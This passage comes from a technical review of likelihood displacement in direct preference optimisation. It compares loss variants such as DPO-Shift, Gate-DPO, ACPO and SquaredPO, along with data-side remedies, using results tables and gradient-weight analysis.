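| SFT on preferred solutions | 65.2 | 79.8 | 16.8 |
| DPO | 61.8 | 82.8 | 12.4 |
| SFT on preferred solutions, then DPO | 60.3 | 83.5 | 10.5 |
| DPO with NLL term | 73.1 | 84.8 | 17.7 |

Under plain DPO, the likelihood of the preferred solutions fell on GSM8K, especially when training started from the SFT model, and barely rose on the other two datasets. With the NLL term, it rose clearly on all three. Pang and colleagues suggest that this difference may help explain why the NLL term improved accuracy.

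However, accuracy does not closely follow displacement. On GSM8K, plain DPO improved accuracy by 6 percentage points even though the preferred solutions became less likely. On MATH, it did not improve accuracy, even though the preferred solutions became slightly more likely. A mathematics problem has one final answer but many valid ways to reach it, so probability can move from one correct solution to another.

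The NLL term may also have helped simply because it is a form of SFT. On ARC-Challenge, SFT alone added 2 points, DPO alone added 5, and the two losses together added 7. On GSM8K, the separate gains add up to 15.8 points, close to the combined gain of 17.5. On MATH, they add up to 4.2, compared with a combined gain of 5.2. Most of the benefit could therefore have come from ordinary training on correct solutions, and little from preventing displacement.

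Running DPO after SFT lowered the SFT model's accuracy by 5 points on GSM8K and 6 on MATH. DPO seems to have undone some of what the model had learned from the correct solutions, and adding an NLL term during DPO would counteract that. But on ARC-Challenge, DPO improved the SFT model by almost 4 points.

Raising the likelihood of preferred completions was not enough on its own either. SFT on the preferred GSM8K solutions made them more likely, but it also raised the likelihood of wrong solutions to almost the same level. Accuracy was 8 points lower than with DPO plus the NLL term, which made correct solutions more likely and wrong ones less likely.

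### Shorter solutions from a reasoning model

Newer experiments on models that write long chains of reasoning give better evidence that the NLL term does more than add SFT. In *ChainPrune*, Pan, Yu and colleagues (2026) tried to shorten such models' reasoning. They sampled 16 solutions to each of about 10,000 mathematics problems. In one of their datasets, which follows a recipe from the Kimi-1.5 model, the preferred completion is the shortest correct solution. The dispreferred completion is either a correct solution at least 1.5 times as long or a wrong solution that is longer.

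They trained DeepSeek-R1-Distilled-Qwen-7B and tested it on problems from the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) and on 500 problems from MATH. The lengths in the table are averages over correct answers only.

| Training | AIME 2024 accuracy | Tokens | MATH500 accuracy | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.8% | 7,346 | 92.4% | 3,709 |
| SFT on preferred solutions | 54.4% | 6,296 | 90.8% | 1,891 |
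| DPO | 51.3% | 6,144 | 90.4% | 2,777 |
| DPO with NLL term | 55.8% | 6,077 | 92.8% | 2,373 |

Pan and colleagues observed that plain DPO lowered the probabilities of both completions, which they attribute to how similar the two completions were. They link the loss of accuracy to this fall in probability. The run with the NLL term produced even shorter correct answers and lost no accuracy, which is evidence against another possible explanation, that plain DPO led to more mistakes by making the model stop reasoning early.

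SFT alone and DPO alone each lowered accuracy here, yet the combination slightly raised it, whereas for Pang and colleagues the separate gains added up. The NLL term therefore seems to have prevented some of the damage from DPO, although the differences are small. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so 3.5 points correspond to about one problem. Averaging over 16 runs, as Pan and colleagues did, reduces the noise from sampling answers but not the uncertainty from having so few problems.

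The largest loss was on programming, which was not in the training data. After plain DPO on mathematics, the 7B model's accuracy on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, fell from 31.3% to 17.0%, and its correct answers were half as long as before. A 1.5B model showed no such loss after the same training and improved on two of the mathematics tests. A fall in the likelihood of mathematics solutions would not by itself show that a model had become worse at programming.

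### Lost ability despite a steady preferred likelihood

Models can also lose abilities when the preferred completions keep their likelihood. In *The Alignment Tax Is Graded*, Yuan (2026) trained Qwen3.5-4B using DPO with log-likelihoods averaged per token, plus an SFT term. The training used adapters on 8 of the model's 32 layers and ran for 180 steps, with eight random seeds.

The 549 training pairs concerned US company filings. In 378 of them, the preferred completion was a long analytical answer, and the dispreferred one was a shortened version of the same answer with the figures, dates and section references removed. The other 171 paired a correct call to a software tool with a call to the wrong tool.

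Yuan tested three tasks with 160 items each. In the extraction task, the model had to return a company's stock ticker, a section and a filing date. In the tool task, it had to write a tool call with the right arguments. In the routing task, it had to classify a query by giving one of five fixed labels. The last column of the table shows the average change in the correct answer's log-likelihood per token.

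| Task | Accuracy before DPO | Accuracy after DPO | Change in points | Change in log-likelihood per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction | 97.5% | 97.0% | −0.6 | −0.15 |
| Tool calls | 98.8% | 95.2% | −3.5 | −1.04 |
| Routing | 93.8% | 63.6% | −30.2 | −1.47 |

No task improved on average, although the first two had almost no room to do so. Before the main runs, Yuan had decided to call an ability preserved only if the change stayed within 5 points in either direction. Extraction passed, but tool calls narrowly failed because the uncertainty over test items extended past the limit. Routing failed by a wide margin with every seed.

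There was almost no displacement on the training pairs. The preferred completions' log-likelihood changed by +0.05 per token when Yuan measured it with the compressed 4-bit weights used in training, and by −0.03 with the original weights. Nearly all the growth in the margin came from the dispreferred completions, which lost 14.2 per token with the 4-bit weights and about 5.9 with the original weights. However, the correct answers to the test items became less likely on all three tasks. The SFT term preserved the likelihood of the completions it trained on, but not that of other correct answers.

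The errors show where some of the probability went. In the routing task, the model invented labels that matched the style of the five options but were not among them, such as one made from the words "total revenues" and a date. These invented labels made up about 20% of answers midway through training and 11% at the end, but the share of answers with a valid but wrong label kept growing and reached 26%.

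In the extraction task, probability moved to equivalent answers instead. About midway through training, the model often wrote "Item 1" where the reference answer had "1", or the reverse. Accuracy was 62% when scoring required an exact match and 99% when it accepted both forms. By the end of training, the correct answers had lost some likelihood, but versions with a wrong ticker or section had lost two to three and a half times as much, so the correct answers had become more likely relative to these errors.

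The drop in likelihood was a poor guide to the drop in accuracy. Likelihood fell 1.4 times as much for routing as for tool calls, but accuracy fell almost nine times as much. Yuan suggests that the fixed structure of a tool call helps the model generate it correctly. Of the 45 tool calls that went from right to wrong across the eight runs, 35 had a wrong ticker, the one part the model had to fill in freely.

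The experiment does not show what caused the damage, because Yuan did not do a run without the SFT term or one with SFT alone. Most preferred completions were long prose, so the SFT term may have made the model worse at giving a one-label answer. Routing differed most from that style and worsened most, but three tasks are too few to establish a link. The likelihoods of the test answers were also measured on the original weights and the accuracies on the compressed ones, so the two may not match exactly.

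### What the preferred likelihood leaves out

Across these experiments, every combination of likelihood and outcome occurred.

| | Better outcome | Worse outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred likelihood fell | Refusals with filtered pairs; GSM8K with DPO | Refusals with original pairs; AIME 2024 with DPO |
| Preferred likelihood rose or stayed level | GSM8K with DPO and NLL term | Routing with SFT term |

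Whether displacement does harm depends on which answers gain probability. A developer can check this by sampling new answers and sorting them by criteria that matter for the task, such as whether they are refusals, reach the right result or use a valid label. The losses on programming and routing are a reason to also test tasks that the preference pairs do not cover.

Sorting answers into good and bad is easy for unsafe requests and multiple-choice questions, but much harder for open-ended requests. Razin and colleagues chose the refusal task partly for this reason. The evidence that displacement is harmless in ordinary instruction following is therefore still indirect, and comes mainly from the quality of DPO-trained models' answers.

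## Changes to the loss

If both completions become less likely because the push against the dispreferred one is too strong, an obvious remedy is to put more weight on raising the preferred completion's likelihood or less on lowering the other's. DPO weights the two equally, unlike most of the losses that researchers have proposed against displacement.

### The ratio of the two weights

For any loss that depends on a pair only through its two log-likelihoods, a small gradient step changes the parameters by

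$$\eta\,(d^+ g^+ - d^- g^-),$$

where $d^+$ is the weight on raising the preferred completion and $d^-$ the weight on lowering the dispreferred one. Yuan and colleagues derive the general condition for the step to do both. If the two gradients have a positive inner product, the ratio of the weights must satisfy

$$\frac{\langle g^+, g^-\rangle}{\|g^+\|^2} \;<\; \frac{d^+}{d^-} \;<\; \frac{\|g^-\|^2}{\langle g^+, g^-\rangle}.$$

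If the inner product is negative, any two positive weights will do.

In the earlier example of displacement, the squared lengths were 4 and 9 and the inner product was 5, so the ratio $d^+/d^-$ must lie between 1.25 and 1.8. The table keeps $d^-$ at 1 and varies $d^+$.

| Ratio | Preferred | Dispreferred | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (DPO) | −1 | −4 | +3 |
| 1.25 | 0 | −2.75 | +2.75 |
| 1.5 | +1 | −1.5 | +2.5 |
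| 1.8 | +2.2 | 0 | +2.2 |
| 2 | +3 | +1 | +2 |

A higher ratio helps the preferred completion but slows the growth of the margin, and above 1.8 the dispreferred completion becomes more likely too.

Chen and colleagues, in *Towards Disentangled Preference Optimization Dynamics*, call the permitted range the disentanglement band. Its midpoint on a logarithmic scale is the ratio of the gradients' lengths, $\|g^-\|/\|g^+\|$, which is 1.5 here. The band narrows as the gradients' directions become more similar. With the same lengths and a cosine of 0.99, it would run only from 1.485 to 1.515, and a fixed ratio would rarely suit every pair and every step. Like the condition for DPO, this one applies to one pair and one small step. Meeting it does not show whether the model's answers improve.

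### The NLL term and DPO-Positive

An NLL term with weight $\lambda$ adds $\lambda$ to $d^+$ and leaves $d^-$ alone. Combined with DPO, it gives the ratio

$$\frac{d^+}{d^-} = 1 + \frac{\lambda}{\beta\,\sigma(-\beta\Delta)}.$$

With $\beta = 0.1$ and $\lambda = 0.05$, the ratio is 2 at the start of training. It rises to about 11.5 when the margin reaches 30, because DPO's weight shrinks as the margin grows while the NLL term's weight stays constant. Late training on well-separated pairs is therefore mostly SFT on the preferred completions.

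Losses that explicitly reward the preferred completion's likelihood reliably raise it. Yuan and colleagues trained Mistral 7B on the TL;DR summaries with four such losses, and the likelihood rose consistently under all of them. One of the four was contrastive preference optimisation (CPO), which drops the reference model from DPO and adds an NLL term. The NLL term can also push the ratio too high. When Chen and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B with CPO, the ratio tended to drift above the band, and both completions became more likely.

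Results for answer quality are less consistent. The term helped on reasoning problems but did not reliably raise win probability in Shi and colleagues' sweep. Filtering the data improved refusal rates more than the term did. In Chen and colleagues' tests of Qwen2.5-7B, CPO averaged 45.3% over six benchmarks and DPO averaged 44.8%, a difference well within the noise.

DPO-Positive, which Pal and colleagues proposed in 2024, adds a penalty only when the preferred completion has become less likely than under the reference model. Let $u^+$ and $u^-$ be the changes in the two log-likelihoods relative to the reference, so that $\Delta = u^+ - u^-$. In the form that Yuan and colleagues give, the loss is

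$$-\log \sigma\big(\beta(u^+ - u^-) - \lambda \max(0, -u^+)\big).$$

DPO-Positive is the same as ordinary DPO when $u^+$, the change in the preferred completion's log-probability relative to the reference model, is positive. When $u^+$ is negative, the penalty raises the ratio of the gradient weight on the preferred completion to that on the dispreferred one from 1 to $1 + \lambda/\beta$. The penalty also keeps the pair's overall weight high. For example, if the log-probability of the preferred completion has fallen by 10 and that of the dispreferred one by 20, with $\beta = 0.1$ and $\lambda = 0.2$, DPO would give the pair a weight of $\sigma(-1) = 0.27$. DPO-Positive gives it $\sigma(1) = 0.73$ and pushes three times as hard on the preferred completion as on the other.

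DPO-Positive was one of the four losses under which the preferred summaries became more likely. That comparison measured only likelihoods, so it does not show whether the model's own summaries improved.

### Dividing by length

SimPO averages log-likelihoods over tokens, which makes the ratio of the weights equal to the ratio of the lengths:

$$\frac{d^+}{d^-} = \frac{|y^-|}{|y^+|}.$$

Length normalisation divides each completion's log-likelihood by its number of tokens. If the dispreferred completion has 200 tokens and the preferred one has 100, the loss gives the preferred completion's gradient twice the weight of the dispreferred one's, whereas DPO weights them equally. This is useful because a longer completion often has a larger gradient. If the lengths are reversed, the preferred completion's gradient gets half the weight of the other, so the loss puts relatively more weight on lowering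 the dispreferred completion's likelihood than DPO does. Length normalisation therefore corrects an imbalance caused by length, but not one caused by the dispreferred tokens being less probable.

Yuan and colleagues found that, on the TL;DR data, the average log-likelihood per token of both the preferred and the rejected completions still fell under SimPO and under a version of IPO that also averages over tokens. SimPO does not consistently improve benchmark scores either. It averaged 45.5% on Chen and colleagues' six tests of Qwen2.5-7B, slightly above DPO, but did far worse than DPO in Li and colleagues' runs from base models.

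### DPO-Shift

DPO-Shift, the method of Yang and colleagues, instead weakens the push down with a factor $f$ below one:

$$-\log \sigma\big(\beta u^+ - f\beta u^-\big).$$

The ratio is $1/f$, or about 1.05 for $f = 0.95$ and 2 for $f = 0.5$.

A theorem in the DPO-Shift paper compares one step of DPO-Shift with one step of DPO. Under DPO-Shift, the preferred log-likelihood changes by an extra amount proportional to $(1-f)\langle g^+, g^-\rangle$, and a smoothed measure of pair accuracy changes by an extra amount proportional to $(1-f)\left(\langle g^+, g^-\rangle - \|g^-\|^2\right)$. In the running example with $f = 2/3$, the change in the preferred log-likelihood rises from −1 to +0.67, while the gain in margin drops from 3 to 1.67.

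Yang and colleagues measured both quantities on UltraFeedback test pairs, using Llama 3-8B after SFT. The inner product was positive for 71.4% of pairs, and the second quantity was negative for 81.7%. Most pairs therefore involve a trade-off between preferred likelihood and margin. For pairs with a negative inner product, weakening the push down on the dispreferred completion makes the preferred completion gain less likelihood. In principle, $f$ should be above one for these pairs, but when the researchers set it to 1.05 for all pairs, the model soon produced unreadable text.

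The preferred likelihood rose as $f$ fell. Scores on MT-Bench, which rates answers from 1 to 10, did not follow it.

| $f$ | Llama 3-8B | Qwen 2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| SFT model, no preference training | 5.640 | 5.880 |
| 1 (DPO) | 6.513 | 6.875 |
| 0.95 | 6.444 | 6.875 |
| 0.9 | 6.738 | 6.725 |
| 0.8 | 6.731 | 6.869 |
| 0.7 | 6.500 | 6.581 |
| 0.5 | 6.118 | 6.150 |

At $f = 0.5$, both models scored clearly below DPO. The researchers tried ten fixed values of $f$, of which three beat DPO on Llama and none did on Qwen. Some schedules that changed $f$ during training did slightly better. MT-Bench has only 80 questions, so differences of 0.2 could easily be noise.

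The row for 0.95 is a clear example of higher likelihood without a higher score. With this setting, the preferred completions in the test set had a perplexity of 4.5, compared with 19.0 for DPO (log-likelihoods per token of −1.50 and −2.94). Yet neither model scored higher on MT-Bench than its DPO counterpart.

DPO-Shift models won more direct comparisons with DPO models, but the test favoured them. The judge had to consider which response was closer in meaning to a reference answer from the dataset, as well as which was more helpful and accurate. The first criterion gives an advantage to a method that makes a model imitate the dataset's preferred answers, whether or not the imitation improves its responses.

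### A factor that depends on the dispreferred completion

DPO-Shift only slightly reduced likelihood displacement in an outside test. Mouiche and Bahi (2026), in *Gradient-Gated DPO*, trained Pythia-410M on 5,000 pairs from HH-RLHF. The log-likelihood of the preferred completions fell by 11.9 under DPO and by 10.6 under DPO-Shift. Mouiche and Bahi argue that a single factor for all pairs is too blunt. They think lowering the likelihood of a dispreferred completion is useful until that completion is very unlikely, after which lowering it further mainly takes probability away from other answers.

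Their method, Gate-DPO, therefore computes a separate factor for each pair:

$$g = \sigma\big(\alpha\,(s - \tau)\big), \qquad \text{loss} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta(u^+ - g\,u^-)\big).$$

Here $s$ is the geometric mean of the token probabilities in the dispreferred completion, $\tau = 0.1$ is a threshold and $\alpha = 50$ sets how sharply the factor changes around it. When $s$ is 0.2, the factor is 0.99 and training is almost ordinary DPO. The factor falls to 0.5 when $s$ is 0.1 and to 0.08 when $s$ is 0.05, so it is about 13 times larger at 0.2 than at 0.05. Another version replaces the geometric mean with the tenth percentile of the token probabilities and uses a threshold of 0.005. That factor never falls below 0.44, so its largest value is less than 2.3 times its smallest.

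The gate also makes the loss saturate later. Suppose $\beta = 0.1$, the preferred completion's log-probability is unchanged, and the dispreferred completion's has fallen by 20. DPO gives the pair a weight of $\sigma(-2) = 0.12$. If the gate multiplies the dispreferred term by 0.1, the weight is $\sigma(-0.2) = 0.45$, so the gradient that raises the preferred completion's likelihood is almost four times as large.

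Mouiche and Bahi compared several losses using Pythia-410M and the HH-RLHF dataset, including Cal-DPO, which adds a term that pulls the model's implicit rewards towards fixed targets. The last column of the table gives the change in the log-likelihood of unrelated responses.

| Loss | Preferred | Margin | Unrelated responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | −11.90 | 14.45 | −27.55 |
| DPO-Shift | −10.60 | 14.81 | −25.07 |
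| IPO | −0.95 | 8.48 | −7.82 |
| Cal-DPO | +1.03 | 7.77 | −3.02 |
| Gate-DPO, geometric mean | +1.17 | 8.48 | −1.42 |
| Gate-DPO, tenth percentile | +1.30 | 8.90 | −3.86 |

Gate-DPO removed the displacement, but so did Cal-DPO, and IPO removed most of it. All three reached much smaller margins than DPO, so part of the benefit may come simply from pushing the two completions in each pair less far apart.

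The result held in all eight combinations of four models and two datasets, with the same thresholds. The largest difference was on Pythia-410M with UltraFeedback, where the change in preferred log-likelihood went from −7.33 under DPO to +11.82. LLaMA-7B had little displacement to correct, since DPO lowered the preferred log-likelihood by only 0.06 on HH-RLHF and raised it by 1.13 on UltraFeedback.

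The evidence on answer quality is much weaker. With GPT-4 and GPT-5.4 as judges, gated models beat their ungated counterparts on 30 held-out UltraFeedback prompts, with win rates from 52.0% to 68.7% across 32 comparisons. With so few prompts, the standard error of a win rate can be as high as 9 percentage points. The 32 results also share prompts and models, so they are far from independent.

Half of these comparisons used LLaMA-7B. DPO had caused almost no displacement in that model, so preventing displacement cannot be the main reason for any advantage there. All the results for Gate-DPO come from the paper that introduced it, which lists standard benchmarks and human judgements as future work.

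### A factor that depends on the margin reached

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ACPO*, apply a similar idea to vision-language models, which answer questions about images. They argue that displacement is especially harmful in these models because the preferred and rejected answers often share correct descriptions of the image. If those descriptions lose probability, the model may rely instead on what usually appears in text.

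Asymmetric constrained preference optimisation (ACPO) sets each pair a target margin that grows with length. It keeps the push down close to full strength until the pair reaches the target, then weakens it as the margin grows further. Writing $r^+ = \beta u^+$ and $r^- = \beta u^-$, the factor on the dispreferred term is

$$\alpha = \frac{r^+ - \delta\,(|y^+| + |y^-|)}{r^-},$$

which the researchers confine to the range from 0.3 to 0.95. They treat it as a constant when computing the gradient. The ratio of the weights therefore lies between 1.05 and 3.3.

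Suppose both completions have 50 tokens and $\delta = 0.1$, so the target is 10. If $r^+ = 2$ and $r^- = -16$, then $\alpha = 0.5$ and the ratio is 2. If $r^-$ has only reached −6, the formula gives 1.33, which the limit reduces to 0.95, and training is close to ordinary DPO. (The paper describes $\delta = 0.1$ as a log-likelihood advantage of 0.1 per token. But its rewards include the factor $\beta$, which is also 0.1, so the advantage is actually 1 per token.)

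The researchers trained InternVL3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters on about 320,000 private preference pairs. Under ACPO, the reward for preferred completions, $r^+$, settled near +10 and the margin near 30. Under DPO, $r^+$ rose early and then fell back to about +2, with a margin of 27. At $\beta = 0.1$, a reward of +2 means that the log-likelihood of the preferred completions was 20 above its starting level. DPO therefore caused no net displacement in this run, although the preferred completions lost part of their early gain in likelihood.

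The clearest difference in task scores was on POPE, which tests whether a model reports objects that are not in an image.

| Model | Before training | DPO | SimPO | DPO-Shift | ACPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3-14B | 88.48 | 86.89 | 87.81 | 89.00 | 89.22 |
| InternVL3-8B | 88.80 | 86.85 | 83.26 | 86.87 | 89.32 |

ACPO improved on the starting models by less than one point, so most of its lead over DPO comes from avoiding the harm DPO did. It gained more on MM-IFEval, a test of following instructions about images, where the 14B model scored 0.480 before training, 0.500 after DPO and 0.570 after ACPO. When the researchers fixed $\alpha$ at 1, which turns the method into DPO, the POPE score fell back to 86.89, while the score on MMBench, a general test of image understanding, stayed at 0.830. The higher likelihood for preferred responses therefore came with fewer invented objects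 but no gain in general ability on MMBench.

DPO-Shift came close to ACPO on POPE at 14B, although its reward for preferred completions rose only about half as much. At 8B it was no better than DPO. Huang and colleagues describe DPO-Shift as adding a fixed offset to the margin, but Yang and colleagues define it differently, so the two teams may have tested different losses.

ACPO's answers also beat those of every other method when Gemini was the judge. However, as in the DPO-Shift comparisons, the judge used the dataset's preferred answers as its standard. The training data are private and no other team has reported results for ACPO, so its advantage has yet to be confirmed on public data.

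### Separate losses for the two completions

The factors in Gate-DPO and ACPO still sit inside a loss on the difference between two terms. A more radical change is to score each completion on its own:

$$\mathcal{L} = \ell^+(u^+) + \ell^-(u^-).$$

Chen and colleagues show that training with either type of loss takes steps along the same two gradients, and that the losses differ only in how they weight them. They call this the incentive-score decomposition, where the incentives are the weights and the scores are the gradients. It lets them compare losses that come from quite different theories.

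One loss with separate terms is DIL-BCE, which treats training as telling preferred completions from dispreferred ones one at a time. Its weights are

$$d^+ = \sigma(-u^+), \qquad d^- = \sigma(u^-).$$

Both weights are 0.5 at the start, as in DPO. If the preferred completion then falls by 2 and the dispreferred one by 5, the weights become 0.88 and 0.007. The upward push on the preferred completion has grown because that completion fell, and the downward push on the dispreferred one has almost stopped because it has fallen far enough. In DPO the two weights would still be equal.

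Self-play preference optimisation (SPPO) also scores the completions separately, with a large positive target for the preferred completion and a large negative target for the dispreferred one. This puts the ratio slightly above one. When Yuan and colleagues trained Mistral 7B with SPPO on the TL;DR data, the preferred summaries became more likely and the dispreferred ones less likely, which plain DPO had not achieved.

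Separate terms do not guarantee this pattern. Direct density ratio optimisation (DDRO) keeps the weight on the preferred completion at 1 and uses

$$d^- = \frac{e^{u^-}}{2 - e^{u^-}}$$

for the other. This weight fades as the dispreferred completion becomes less likely, but grows without limit as its probability approaches twice the reference value. On Pythia-2.8B, Chen and colleagues found that DDRO could leave the band and fail to preserve the preferred completion.

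### Setting the ratio directly

Since the middle of the band is known, training can aim for it. Yuan and colleagues suggested dividing each completion's gradient by its norm, which gives exactly the ratio $\|g^-\|/\|g^+\|$. Chen and colleagues developed a version called reward calibration that works with any of these losses. At each step, it multiplies one gradient by a factor and divides the other by the same factor to put the ratio in the middle of the band. For DPO in the running example, the factor is $\sqrt{1.5} \approx 1.22$. The preferred completion then gains 0.82 instead of losing 1, and the dispreferred one loses 1.22.

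The calibration uses the same low-compute gradient estimates as the test of the condition, smoothed over steps, so it increased the training time for Mistral-7B only from 11 hours to 11.4. On models from Pythia-410M to Mistral-7B, the calibrated runs entered the band more often and stayed there longer, usually after a short initial phase.

The effect on benchmark scores varied between runs. The table gives average scores over six tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics, after one pass through UltraFeedback.

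| Loss | Mistral-7B | With calibration | Qwen2.5-7B | With calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 24.26 | 36.44 | 44.80 | 45.28 |
| CPO | 35.86 | 36.25 | 45.30 | 45.31 |
| SimPO | 36.36 | 36.37 | 45.52 | 45.78 |
| DIL-BCE | 36.39 | 36.34 | 43.72 | 45.05 |
| DDRO | 16.53 | 36.34 | 45.25 | 45.20 |

Calibration seems to have fixed two failed runs on Mistral-7B and changed little else. All the other Mistral scores lie between 35.9 and 36.4, so these tests hardly distinguish one working loss from another. On Qwen, DIL-BCE without calibration scored below DPO, even though its weights are better balanced in theory.

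The 12-point gain for DPO on Mistral is also doubtful, and an error in the evaluation may explain much of it. Before calibration, the DPO and DDRO models have identical scores on three of the six tests, including 22.70% on ARC, where most questions have four options and guessing would give about 25%. The DPO model also solved 37.6% of the GSM8K word problems, as many as the undamaged models, so the identical scores cannot be explained by both losses having damaged the models so badly that they gave the same useless answers.

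Open-ended questions give better evidence of answer quality. On the AlpacaEval 2.0 prompts, Pythia-2.8B trained with calibrated DPO won 70.6% of comparisons with its uncalibrated baseline when DeepSeek V3.2 was the judge, and almost the same share when GPT-4-Turbo was. With DIL-BCE, which already showed little displacement, the calibrated model won only 51.4% of comparisons with its baseline. We would expect this difference if displacement had been lowering the quality of the DPO model's answers.

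However, the learning rate for this model was over 300 times that for Mistral-7B, so plain DPO may have been an unusually weak baseline. No other team has yet reported a test of reward calibration.

### A different penalty for leaving the reference model

Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, look for the cause further back, in the KL penalty from which DPO derives. The KL divergence belongs to a family called f-divergences,

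$$D_f = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, f\!\left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right),$$

and corresponds to $f(t) = t \log t$. With another function $f$, the derivation gives the loss

$$-\log \sigma\big(\beta f'(t^+) - \beta f'(t^-)\big),$$

where $t^+$ and $t^-$ are the two completions' probabilities divided by their reference probabilities. Earlier work required $f$ to be convex. Pipano and colleagues prove that this is unnecessary. If the slope $f'(t)$ has a limit as $t$ approaches zero, the derivation works exactly when that limit is minus infinity.

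They also ask which of these functions let the preferred completion keep its likelihood. The loss involves only completions in the dataset, so it is also the correct loss for a flawed version of the RLHF problem, in which the penalty applies only to those completions and probability can move freely to all others.

Suppose that, for a given prompt, some completion outside the dataset has at least as high a reward as every completion in it. This is likely when the dataset has only two completions for that prompt. The best policy for the flawed problem then gives each dataset completion at most $c$ times its reference probability, where $c$ minimises $f$. For the KL divergence, $c$ is $1/e \approx 0.37$, so the log-likelihood of both completions must fall at least 1 below its reference value. An $f$ that doesn't force this kind of fall must have $c \geq 1$.

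The function they chose, $f(t) = \tfrac{1}{2}(\log t)^2$, is lowest at $t = 1$. If the best completion outside the dataset has a reward 1 higher than a completion in the dataset and $\beta = 0.1$, the best policy lowers the dataset completion's log-likelihood by 11 under the KL penalty, but by only 1.75 under the new penalty. The condition on $c$ is necessary, but Pipano and colleagues have not proved that it is sufficient. It also describes the best solutions of the flawed problem, which training may not reach.

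The resulting loss, SquaredPO, is

$$-\log \sigma\big(\beta u^+ e^{-u^+} - \beta u^- e^{-u^-}\big).$$

Pipano and colleagues describe this loss as DPO with a $\beta$ that rises for a completion as its probability falls. Differentiating the loss shows that it does not work by giving more weight to the preferred completion. The weights on the gradients of the preferred and dispreferred completions' log-probabilities are proportional to $(1-u^+)e^{-u^+}$ and $(1-u^-)e^{-u^-}$, where $u^+$ and $u^-$ are the changes in those log-probabilities from the reference model. If the preferred completion's log-probability has fallen by 1 and the dispreferred completion's by 2, the ratio of the preferred weight to the dispreferred weight is about 0.25, compared with 1 in DPO.

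SquaredPO's protection seems to come from how soon its loss stops pushing down the dispreferred completion. With $\beta = 0.01$, the value used in the experiments, this push grows much stronger as the completion loses probability, then dies out. If the preferred completion's probability doesn't change, the push falls below 1% of its initial strength once the dispreferred completion has lost about 5.5 nats of log-probability. The same decline in DPO would require a margin of more than 500 nats. SquaredPO also limits gains, since the weight on the preferred completion turns negative once its probability exceeds $e$ times the reference value.

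When Llama-3-8B-Instruct was trained for four passes over the TL;DR data, preferred completions still lost likelihood under SquaredPO, but much less than under DPO. Of the preferred completions that lost likelihood in the first pass, 99.6% kept losing it in every later pass under DPO, compared with 4.2% under SquaredPO. For Qwen2-0.5B trained on UltraFeedback, the shares were 35.6% under DPO and 1.6% under SquaredPO.

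GPT-4 judged quality by comparing the models' summaries of 512 held-out posts with the starting model's. The table includes χPO, an earlier loss that adds a chi-squared penalty to the KL divergence and has $c \approx 0.57$.

| Passes through the data | SquaredPO | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.8% | 51.2% | 51.8% |
| 2 | 50.6% | 48.9% | 45.0% |
| 4 | 51.0% | 48.3% | 34.7% |

SquaredPO prevented the decline that DPO showed with longer training. But its margins of error were 0.7 to 1.1 points, so its summaries were barely distinguishable in quality from those of the model it started from. After one pass, before DPO had declined, SquaredPO's smaller displacement gave it no advantage on general benchmarks either. It won 29.2% of length-corrected comparisons on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 29.6% for DPO, and scored 7.924 on MT-Bench, compared with DPO's 7.925.

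Only Pipano and colleagues have reported results for SquaredPO. They used standard DPO settings and did not tune them for the new loss. Since SquaredPO stops pushing after a much smaller change in likelihood, a different $\beta$ might let the model learn more from the pairs, possibly with more displacement.

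## Changes to the data and to where completions come from

Lowering a completion's likelihood does the most damage when the completion is already unlikely, because of the squeezing effect. Developers can make the dispreferred completion more likely before DPO starts, or train on different completions, rather than weaken how strongly DPO lowers the likelihood of dispreferred completions.

### SFT on both completions

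Ren and Sutherland propose running SFT on both the preferred and the dispreferred completions before ordinary DPO. Although the dispreferred completions are worse, both completions in a pair are often reasonable, and Ren and Sutherland expect DPO to easily lower the likelihood of the dispreferred ones again.

The four-token example shows why this should help. In that example, the dispreferred token had a probability of 0.01, and pushing it down raised only the most likely token. Suppose SFT on both completions has changed the probabilities to 0.50, 0.12, 0.08 and 0.30, with the dispreferred token last. For a small step, each other token now gains probability if its current probability exceeds $0.36 - 0.30 = 0.06$, so all three do.

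Ren and Sutherland tested the idea on Qwen1.5-1.8B with 5,000 pairs from HH-RLHF. They trained one model with two passes of SFT on the preferred completions and another with two passes on both the preferred and the rejected completions, then gave both models the same DPO training. Two judges compared the models' answers to about 1,000 test questions. The table shows how often the model with SFT on both kinds of completion won.

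| Passes of DPO | GPT-3.5-Turbo as judge | Claude 3 Haiku as judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47% | 47% |
| 2 | 65% | 52% |
| 4 | 69% | 60% |
| 6 | 67% | 54% |

Before DPO the new model was slightly worse, as expected after training on worse answers. After four passes both judges found it clearly better, though by different margins. Each figure has a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, so Claude's 52% after two passes could be a tie. The extra SFT did not stop longer training from harming the model, since both judges preferred the new model after four passes to the same model after six.

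The preferred completions still lost likelihood during DPO, but more slowly than in the ordinary run. Squeezing is one explanation. Another follows from Rafailov and colleagues' argument that the reference model's own samples must become less likely on average. After SFT on both preferred and dispreferred completions, the dispreferred ones can account for most of that fall. The new pipeline also used twice as many SFT examples per pass, and no run controlled for the extra training.

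### True and implied chances of winning

Which completions gain likelihood also depends on what they compete against. Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, compare two probabilities for a completion $y$. The first, $P_{\text{true}}$, is its actual chance of beating a competitor drawn from the data. The second, $P_{\text{model}}$, is the chance that the current policy implies, which is the average of $\sigma(\beta\Delta)$ over the same competitors. In their theorem, a small gradient step changes the log-likelihood of $y$ in proportion to

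$$q(x,y)\,\big(P_{\text{true}} - P_{\text{model}}\big)\,\|\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\|^2,$$

where $q(x,y)$ is how often the prompt and completion appear in the data. The completion gains likelihood if its true chance of winning is higher than the implied one, and loses likelihood if it is lower.

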